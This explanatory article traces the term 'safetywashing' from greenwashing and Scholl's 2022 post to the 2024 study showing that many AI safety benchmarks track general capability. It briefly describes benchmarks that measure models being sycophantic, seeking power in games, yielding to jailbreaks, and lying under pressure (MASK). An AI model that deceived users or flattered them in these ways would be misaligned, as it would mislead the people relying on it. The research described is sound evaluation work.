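# Safetywashing: presenting capability gains and publicity as AI safety progress

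## What safetywashing means and where the word came from

Safetywashing means misleadingly presenting work, a product or an organisation as contributing more to artificial intelligence (AI) safety than it does. For example, a company might train a larger language model, find that it gives fewer wrong answers than the previous one, and announce an advance in AI safety. The new model may simply know more. That makes it a better product, and perhaps a safer one for some uses, but the company would have built it anyway. By calling it a safety advance, the company takes credit for safety work that nobody did.

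Arguments about safetywashing often refer to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. They also refer to general capabilities, a model's broad knowledge and reasoning, which raise its scores on many different tests at once. Another common term is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people want them to pursue. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe alignment as work on hazards such as dishonesty and power-seeking, and count it as one branch of AI safety. People speaking loosely use "alignment" and "safety" interchangeably.

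Capability gains are easy to mislabel as safety gains because capability and safety overlap. As Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, a more intelligent model can avoid more failures. It can also do more damage, on its own or in the hands of a malicious user. A capability gain therefore has a mixed effect on safety, and someone can present it as a safety gain by citing only the benefits.

### Greenwashing and ethics washing

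The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means misleadingly presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. According to Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability*, Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay about hotel notices. Errol Oh adds in *Scrubbing out the greenwash* that a resort in Fiji was asking guests to reuse their towels to help the environment while it expanded rapidly with little regard for the environment. Reusing towels also reduced the resort's laundry bill.

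The term "ethics washing" appeared about three decades later and is much closer to AI. It means using ethics language, boards or guidelines to look responsible without changing conduct, often to avoid regulation. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credited the term to a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden, and argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as the easy alternative to law. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

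The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" as one of the 52 members of the expert group behind the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. In slides from March 2019, *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger (2019) defined it as staging ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His op-ed that April, which survives in excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on their subject. Critics can evidently make a charge of washing and still respect what they criticize. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that some critics of company ethics lacked that respect and had begun to dismiss moral philosophy itself as a façade.

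### Scholl's post

On 1 July 2022, Adam Scholl published a short post called *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. The post (Scholl, 2022) begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl wrote that Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. In a footnote, Scholl traced this claim to a book that seemed hostile to Chevron, *The Corporate Planet*, and "wouldn't be stunned" if the claim were misleading, though the preserve and the advertisements certainly existed.

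Newspaper reporting from 1988 supports much of this account. The Los Angeles Times, in *Chevron Does*, reported that the advertising campaign cost $4.4 million a year and had six commercials, one of them about the butterflies. The preserve lay inside Chevron's El Segundo refinery complex, and the company had just agreed to pay $1.5 million in penalties for illegally dumping pollutants from that refinery into Santa Monica Bay. Chevron's manager of community affairs responded that the lawsuit did not detract from the good news. The newspaper also reported that Chevron had spent some $137 million on environmental projects at its refineries in 1987, about thirty times the advertising budget, which complicates the view that the company only advertised. It did not report the cost of maintaining the preserve's two acres, so Scholl's contrast still rests on the book.

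Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some good. The hotel towel signs probably help the environment a little, and Scholl was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But hotels might care less about wasted water if utilities cost less. Scholl's prediction about AI was also based on incentives. Alignment was attracting more money, attention and people every year, and as it grew, more people would have a reason to misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as "alignment-friendly".

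Scholl thought some of this was already happening, and the post gives one example. A new company aimed to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program operate another.) The company, which Scholl did not name, called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the project would help alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences, and because AI systems that knew how to use all the APIs could act in the physical world more easily, which people often wish they could.

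Wanting AI that can act in the world is mostly wanting a more useful product. The argument from preferences is stronger, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had answered its general form a month earlier. They argued that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on user preferences can amount to making it more capable, even when researchers call those preferences "human values".

Scholl acknowledged having talked to nobody at the company and knowing its plans only from its website. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but added "I might be missing something". One company's slogan is thin evidence for a trend across a field, but Scholl was mainly proposing a word, arguing that people notice a thing more easily once it has a name and can then avoid it more easily.

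### What readers made of it

Scholl proposed the word, but may not have coined it. A commenter named jacquesthibs remembered hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and maybe Slack. Scholl replied that a search of Google and LessWrong before writing had turned up little. Both can be right, since a search engine would miss most of that talk. The commenter's memory may also blend two words, because "ethics washing" was in use that same year. The word is also easy to coin independently. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, drew the same parallel with greenwashing six months after Scholl, and explained in a footnote that the draft already existed when Vaintrob found Scholl's post. The word stuck on LessWrong, where a commenter named habryka reported using it at least every week or two, and writers were still linking to *Safetywashing* in March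 2026.

Valentine, another commenter, attributed both greenwashing and safetywashing to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. Funders cannot see directly how much a project reduces the danger from AI, so they rely on signs such as a stated concern for alignment or a paragraph on safety in a paper. Once those signs bring in money and recruits, people start producing them, which they can do without lying. The commenter trevor saw a similar problem with Scholl's own proposal, because posts that teach a community what to look out for also change what it expects, and both adversaries and wishful thinkers adapt to the new expectations.

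The most personal reply came from MathiasKB, who had quit a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. MathiasKB had concluded that the real aim all along was to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety". Most of the people MathiasKB spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar errors, justifying work with unpromising direct effects by its indirect benefits, such as building skills or gaining influence. MathiasKB compared this to bans on plastic straws, which let people feel they are doing something about the climate. TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, objected that indirect effects are often very large, and that policy is a much bigger part of the AI problem than straws are of the climate problem. This is a fair defence of policy work, but it does not justify choosing that work for how it looks.

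People also disagreed somewhat about who falls for safetywashing. The commenter jimrandomh had a hard time imagining a smart person believing the argument about APIs, and expected such claims to work on politicians, the general public, and capabilities researchers who want to ease their own discomfort. On this account, a company can also use an absurd claim to affiliate itself with AI safety, without suffering for it unless somebody objects. MathiasKB's story suggests that safetywashing fools a wider range of people, since someone who changes careers over AI safety is paying attention to the subject.

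### The dispute over X-Risk Sheets

The highest-scoring reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who offered a remedy. In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika had published the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to include in papers that they present as reducing existential risk, the risk of something that permanently curtails humanity's long-term potential. It has fifteen questions, some with written answers and some with a box to tick. Eight of them ask how the work makes advanced AI safer, such as which hazards it affects and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life.

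Six more questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors must explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and must name a way in which it could hasten capabilities or the onset of existential risks. They tick one box if the work helps research towards any of a long list of ordinary AI aims, including prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency, and another if it helps research towards skills associated with general cognitive ability or educational attainment in people. The last question lets authors add anything else. According to the instructions, no single answer is decisive.

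As an example, Hendrycks linked to the sheet in a paper from the day before, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which presents 6,707 forecasting questions for testing how well AI models predict events. The paper argues that better forecasts would help political leaders avoid moments that could spark a large conflict, which would speed up the use of AI as a weapon. It also says that better forecasting "could potentially improve general capabilities", and the box for general prediction is ticked. It describes this danger as limited, because IQ hardly predicts forecasting ability at the extremes, and suggests that safety researchers should drop the problem if the capability gains prove hard to avoid.

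This did not impress the commenter Bird Concept, who had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions on AI and had stopped because they believed the work didn't really matter for alignment. The sheet reminded Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires in undergraduate psychology classes, where most students did what they wanted and then bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. Bird Concept argued that, at that level of abstraction, researchers could find some corner case in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk. Using the sheets frequently would therefore *increase* safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say that their work helps.

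TW123 agreed that people would exploit the questionnaires, but thought that blog posts, personal influence and vagueness were already far easier to exploit. Authors who fill in a questionnaire cannot adjust their story to each audience. They have to either admit that they are doing capabilities work or construct "a contorted and falsifiable argument" that they are not, which critics can then challenge point by point. TW123 would have been a bit worried if every conference had adopted the questionnaire, and preferred to require it only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek AI safety money.

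The forecasting sheet partly supports each of them. Bird Concept could quote and attack a specific sentence because the authors had written their claim down. But a test of forecasting accuracy cannot show that political leaders would use the forecasts, or that fewer wars would follow. The authors therefore did not measure the most important link in their safety case, and someone has to question them about it. TW123 wrote that if funders merely look at which boxes have ticks, "no x-risk sheet can save them".

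### Deception and sincere error

People use "safetywashing" to describe mislabelled research results, mislabelled organisations and sincere errors, and establishing each requires different evidence.

Researchers mislabel a result when they present it as a safety advance although it mainly affects general capabilities. They may do this sincerely, and a critic can test for it without knowing their motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both its safety metric and ordinary capability scores. In 2024, Hendrycks and other colleagues extended this comparison to whole benchmarks.

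The evidence that an organisation is mislabelled comes from its conduct, such as how it divides its money and staff between safety and everything else. Definitions of the older terms differ on whether intent is required. Metzinger's definition of ethics washing includes a purpose, which is to stage a debate in order to delay regulation. The environmental law group ClientEarth holds that an institution with the best intentions can slip into greenwashing when it fails to live up to its promises. Scholl treated deception as central to greenwashing but allowed that the people involved may earnestly care. On that usage, an organisation can be safetywashing even if its leaders are sincere, provided that the picture they give is misleading.

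MathiasKB described sincere error, in which a person wrongly believes that their work makes AI safer and so has no intent to deceive. If that person then convinces funders or recruits of this, they are safetywashing in the full sense, though in good faith. If they keep the belief to themselves, they are closer to a victim of safetywashing than a practitioner.

Unlike an accusation of safetywashing, an accusation of lying requires intent, so the accuser needs evidence of what people knew when they spoke. Scholl had a slogan and some website copy, which was enough to question a label but not to accuse anyone of lying.

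## The 2024 study of safety benchmarks that track capability

By 2024, AI researchers had dozens of safety benchmarks, covering honesty, bias, ethics, resistance to misuse and other topics. Few people had checked whether these benchmarks measured something other than general capability, though it was usually easy to argue that they did. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked many of them at once in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* The twelve researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and several universities. Dan Hendrycks, who had answered Scholl's post with the X-Risk Sheet two years earlier, contributed the idea. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

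Ren and colleagues wanted to help researchers find differential safety progress, which is improvement in a safety property beyond what comes with greater general capability. Suppose a company's old model scored 65 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 75. If other models as capable as the new one also score about 75, the company has made no differential progress, even though the ten points are real. The researchers compare this with ordinary computing, where people can easily tell a faster program from a more secure one. If speed and security were as hard to separate as capability and safety are in AI, someone could pass off a speed-up as security research.

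### From twelve benchmarks to one score

To find out whether a safety benchmark tracks capability, the researchers first needed a measure of capability. They started with a table with one row for each language model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and Winogrande (puzzles that require common sense). They made separate tables for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

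They then standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average score on a benchmark is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, a model that scores 70 gets a 1. Without this step, benchmarks with more widely spread scores would count for more than the others.

The next step was principal component analysis, a common way of summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. Each model can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and it is described by twelve weights, one per benchmark. Multiplying a model's standardised scores by these weights and adding the results gives the model's position along that direction, which Ren and colleagues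 call its capabilities score.

Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct had the highest capabilities score, 4.85. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat scored −7.56. Zero is the average of the models in the table, so a model's score depends on which other models are included.

This number captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks for chat models and 78.3% for base models. That is a lot for a single number, but it misses almost 30% of the variation among chat models, which includes cases where a model is unusually good at maths for its general level.

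The researchers also estimated how much computation each model's training used. When no figure had been published, they multiplied the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text in the training data) and by six. By this rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. They obtained estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. For base models, the capabilities score had a 96.5% correlation with training compute, even though the score is calculated from benchmark results alone.

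### Comparing the rankings

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated a capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on that benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When no two models tie, the formula is

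ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an example with five models and invented scores, in which rank 5 is the highest:

| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | Benchmark 1 | Rank | Benchmark 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5 | 81 | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 2.5 | 4 | 74 | 4 | 35 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 60 | 2 | 58 | 4 |
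| D | −2.0 | 2 | 66 | 3 | 49 | 3 |
| E | −5.0 | 1 | 52 | 1 | 70 | 5 |

On benchmark 1, only C and D have swapped places. Their squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could raise its score on this benchmark just by building a more capable model. On benchmark 2 the differences are 3, 3, −1, −1 and −4, and their squares add up to 36. The correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so more capable models generally do worse.

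Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models. A "safety" benchmark with a capabilities correlation of 80% is therefore about as close to general capability as the capability benchmarks are.

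Rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If the best model scored 52 on a safety benchmark and the worst scored 50, the correlation could still be 100%, but the improvement would be too small to impress anyone. The paper also considers the slope, or how steeply the safety score rises with the capabilities score. A benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

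### What the study found

The table gives the main results for chat models. The researchers reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
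| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% (with MMLU accuracy) | not given |
| BBQ ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get around a model's safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
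| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability. One of these was ETHICS, which Hendrycks, a coauthor of the study, had led, so the team did not simply favor its own work.

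The list of safety benchmarks includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Hard questions are useful for these experiments, but a model that answers more of them correctly is mainly more knowledgeable. The paper classes both QuALITY and GPQA as capability benchmarks.

The ethics results suggest a distinction between what a model knows and what it tends to do. A model needs knowledge to recognise that an action is wrong, and ETHICS scores rise with capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behaviour, and more capable models generally did worse on both. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only as a possibility, and warn against using it to guess a benchmark's correlation with capability instead of measuring it.

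WMDP has the most negative correlations because the researchers inverted its score. Its questions cover hazardous subjects, and more capable models answer more of them correctly, which is the opposite of what a safety researcher wants. A developer cannot improve the inverted score by making a model generally smarter, but can improve it by removing the dangerous knowledge or getting the model to withhold it. The result also shows why the paper rejects the idea that progress in capability makes AI safer overall, since the same training that helps a model avoid misconceptions can teach it more about weapons.

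According to the paper, the analysis generally does not change markedly for base models. This is true of most benchmarks at the top of the table, but less so further down. The correlation for BBQ ambiguous was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. For one of the jailbreak tests, it was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Chat training evidently changes how some safety properties relate to capability, so these figures describe a particular set of models and how developers trained them.

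The study used only open models from 2024 or earlier, from families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma. The researchers left out closed models mainly for technical reasons. As a check, they calculated a capabilities score for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it was clearly higher than the score of any open model in the study. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so some of the study's percentages may be quite different now.

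### Why the choice of metric matters

Calibration is the study's clearest example of an area where a capability gain can look like a safety gain. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. This matters for safety because people need to know when to rely on a model's answers.

The Brier score, a popular metric, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. In a simple version that counts only the model's confidence in its chosen answer, the score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a refinement term. The refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is correct at a given level of confidence. Once a model is right more than half the time, this term shrinks as the model becomes more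 accurate.

A model that always assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The calibration part of its Brier score is therefore zero, and its total score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that always assigns 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Anyone who reads the Brier score as a measure of calibration would wrongly conclude that the second model is much better calibrated, because its higher accuracy lowers its score.

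A badly calibrated model can even get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one. Suppose a third model gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.1. Squaring this gives 0.01, and adding the refinement term of 0.09 gives a Brier score of 0.10. That is far better than the score of the first model, which was perfectly calibrated.

The alternative is RMS (root mean square) calibration error, which is the square root of the first part alone. It would give the first two models a perfect zero and the third 0.1. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations with accuracy were 98.5% and 15.2%. On two other sets of questions, the correlations for RMS calibration error in chat models were 38.6% and 47.9%,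 so it is not completely independent of accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but they object to using it to compare different models.

TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities also depends on how answers are scored. The 81.2% in the table comes from a multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and a GPT-4o judge graded only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the score also took into account whether the answers were informative. A weak model can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment", but it needs knowledge to give an answer that is both true and informative. Two developers could therefore both report TruthfulQA scores that measure quite different things.

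### How a capability result becomes a safety claim

The paper's example of a developer misusing a benchmark involves BBQ, a test of social bias. Each item in *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has two versions. The ambiguous version leaves out the information needed to answer the question. For instance, the model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds the missing information, so the model only has to read it and answer.

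The disambiguated questions mostly test reading comprehension, and their capabilities correlation was 76.8%. They can also reveal something about bias, because a biased model might ignore what it has read. Ren and colleagues describe them as a foil for the ambiguous questions, and criticise Google DeepMind for presenting them as a safety metric.

They criticise *Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of small open models, which includes both versions of BBQ in a table of safety results. On the disambiguated questions, the version that tracks capability, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 85.08, slightly ahead of the rival model from Mistral at 84.45. On the ambiguous questions, Gemma scored 86.06, well behind Mistral's 97.53. The report's conclusion says that the Gemma models "outperform competitors on 6 standard safety benchmarks", without naming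 the six. The table discloses both BBQ results, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would get a more favourable picture.

Developers still use BBQ in much the same way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy on BBQ as the only bias benchmark used in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. Research from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher often counts as safety research by default, even when it would be seen as an ordinary capabilities paper if others had written it. Companies report safety metrics that track capability to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. And researchers who need funding describe their work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers. All three are plausible, and the last is close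 to what Scholl had predicted, but the paper does not measure how common any of them is. Its correlations show only that a company or researcher could present a capability gain as a safety gain on these benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues also doubt that voluntary norms will solve the problem. A benchmark's creators can ask people to hold the model constant when comparing safety methods, or to use a metric that controls for capability. Hendrycks proposed such metrics in early work on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Once a benchmark is popular, developers face pressure to raise their scores by whatever means are easiest. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does.

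### The bitter lesson and the recommendations

The paper's advice on what safety researchers should work on draws on Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. For example, the program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

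Ren and colleagues apply this to safety. If a safety property improves whenever developers train a bigger model, developers will improve it anyway, because they want bigger models for other reasons. Safety researchers should use their limited time on problems that will remain or get worse. In their Alignment Forum summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, Ren and colleagues advise, "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." They add that if AI systems start to automate AI research, only a small amount of computing power may be available for safety, and using it on something roughly equivalent to making those systems smarter would be a waste.

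On this argument, a high correlation with capability can be a good sign for a safety property, even though it counts against the benchmark. If the benchmark really measures the property, more capable models will probably have more of it. The summary even describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that researchers can work on other problems.

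The argument depends on the correlations lasting, and the authors acknowledge that they may not last. TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale when models were weaker, and the authors thought it reasonable to expect sycophancy to change in the same way. A researcher who chose sycophancy because of its −66.8% correlation might be working on a problem that was about to shrink. The summary treats the correlations as a starting point for deciding what to work on. It also limits the argument to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, excluding those that check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

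The paper is much more critical of what it calls alignment theory, meaning the use of abstract arguments to decide which problems in deep learning matter. For most areas, it sets out intuitive arguments on both sides before giving the data. On robustness to adversarial inputs, which people design to make a model fail, one argument is that a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. The opposing argument is that humans are intelligent and still fall for optical illusions. ANLI, a fixed set of questions that people wrote to fool older models, had a capabilities correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from either argument. That is a good reason to measure, but a set of correlations is not enough to support the paper's claim that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm".

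The paper ends with three recommendations. Creators of safety benchmarks should report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with capabilities, and they should try to design benchmarks that do not track capability. Developers should not claim to have improved safety unless they have made differential progress, and they should not use highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of such progress. The paper also calls for regularly rechecking old benchmarks, because new training techniques can change the correlations.

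Six of the study's twelve authors tried to follow the second recommendation in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which aims to measure honesty separately from knowledge. TruthfulQA mixes the two. The researchers first give a model a task that pressures it to say something false. They then ask it about the same fact neutrally, three times, to establish what it believes. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not that belief is correct, so an ignorant model can get a perfect honesty score. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so a developer could not have raised the honesty score just by training a larger model.

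## What a correlation with capability does and does not show

Ren and colleagues inferred from a pattern across models that developers could raise certain safety scores just by making a model more capable. Two readers questioned this inference in the comments on the researchers' summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*. adamk, a coauthor of the paper, replied to both.

### Whether the correlations will last

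The commenter shash42 pointed out that more capable models may simply be newer, and that developers have probably given newer models more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation. Suppose capability had no effect on truthfulness, but every year developers built larger models and also trained them harder to avoid misconceptions. The larger models would still be more truthful, even though a company that only added computing power would see no improvement in truthfulness. On this view, the correlations reflect how AI happened to develop and are weak evidence about the benchmarks. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could even turn positive with the same questions.

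adamk conceded most of this. The correlations depend on which models and which capability benchmarks the researchers chose, and nobody should read them as evidence of a causal connection. Nor did the team claim that they would persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. adamk defended them as "a practical starting point" for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow. The paper itself is bolder, since it says that a benchmark with a high correlation "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes".

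For some benchmarks, the paper contains a better answer than adamk's. Differences in later safety training cannot explain base models' scores, yet Ren and colleagues found that base models' scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a 69.7% correlation with capabilities, compared with 81.2% for chat models. For sycophancy, the correlations were almost identical, at −65.6% for base models and −66.8% for chat models. The correlations with training compute are less helpful here, because developers have also used more compute over time.

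Still, at least one of these relationships has already changed. Ren and colleagues recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that even larger models then reversed the trend.

shash42 also worried that people could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models with heavy safety training. adamk thought the method made most sense when researchers compare models built with the same mix of training techniques, or even models from a single family. That would remove some of the differences that shash42 had in mind, but it would also leave fewer models to compare.

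Small samples can produce misleading correlations even when nobody intends to mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. A model's specificity is the share of safe records it labels correctly. The correlation between specificity and scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among twenty.

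The same researchers initially saw a trade-off between specificity and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with eighteen. When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a more reliable basis than seven or nine, but several belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 26 independent models would.

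### How much the scores move, and what the test is for

The other commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the paper pairs correlation with slope when it describes which benchmarks are useful for safetywashing. For an ordinary correlation r, the slope of the line through the data is

slope = r × (spread of safety scores ÷ spread of capabilities scores)

where spread means standard deviation. The capabilities scores are the same for every benchmark, so the only thing that the slope adds is the spread of the safety scores. Suppose two benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.9, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on one and half a point on the other. A model that is one standard deviation more capable will typically score 9 points higher on the first and 0.45 points higher on the second. (The formula holds only roughly for the rank correlations that the study uses.)

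nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread directly, or else reporting only the slope. adamk, speaking personally, agreed that the spread was the more natural way to describe the point. If scaling barely moves a score, a technique that really improves safety will usually stand out, though adamk added that this is "definitely not always true". The paper's main results list correlations without slopes, so they don't show how large a gain a company could advertise on each benchmark.

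The purpose of a test also matters. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs a test on which knowledgeable models do well. A strong correlation with capability is not a flaw in such tests, and Ren and colleagues leave them out of their argument. But the same questions can be used to detect a danger and to guide work on reducing it. An evaluator can use WMDP to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and a researcher can use it to measure how well a technique removes that knowledge. A critic therefore has to consider what a developer claimed based on a score, as well as the benchmark's correlation with capability.

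### If larger models really are more truthful

A deeper objection is that a capability gain can also make people safer. A carmaker that fits better brakes because customers want them has still made a safer car. Similarly, if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, and the people who rely on them make fewer dangerous mistakes as a result, an AI company could reasonably call that improvement a safety gain.

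Ren and colleagues answer that other risks, such as help with building weapons, grow with scale. A company that calls a new model "safer" because of its TruthfulQA score leaves out those risks.

This is a good reply to the claim that a model is safer overall, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the model gives fewer false answers, which may be true and useful. It also does not show that the overall risk has gone up. That would require estimating and comparing the harm caused by false answers and the harm caused by dangerous knowledge, and a correlation measures neither. The reply also leaves open how to divide the credit. The carmaker can truthfully say that its cars stop sooner, but it would mislead people if it credited the brakes to a safety department that had nothing to do with them.

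A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability also doesn't establish that the safety property itself has improved. The property may get better with scale, or the benchmark may capture only the easy part of it. In a footnote, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research* acknowledges the second possibility. For example, some people fear that a very capable model will understand what its users want and still pursue something else in unusual situations. MT-Bench, which grades the quality of replies in conversation, is unlikely to reveal that, however closely its scores track capability.

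Following the paper's advice to leave such properties to the people building larger models would be a serious mistake if the benchmark score improves with scale but the property itself does not. The correlation is the same whether or not the property improves, so the advice requires separate evidence that the benchmark measures the property.

Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random, for example, would have a correlation of about zero.

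### Discriminant validity

Social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades by checking tests for convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is evidence that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity is evidence that it does not simply track tests of something else. A benchmark with random scores would lack convergent validity, while a reading test relabelled as a bias test would lack discriminant validity.

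In September 2026, Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which the answer format distorted the rankings. They then compared the model rankings from each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

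Benchmarks for the same capability generally correlated with one another, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. These results broadly support Ren and colleagues, and they cover twice as many models, including closed ones. The main findings also held when the researchers separated models released before October 2024 from later ones, which should somewhat reassure anyone who shares shash42's worry.

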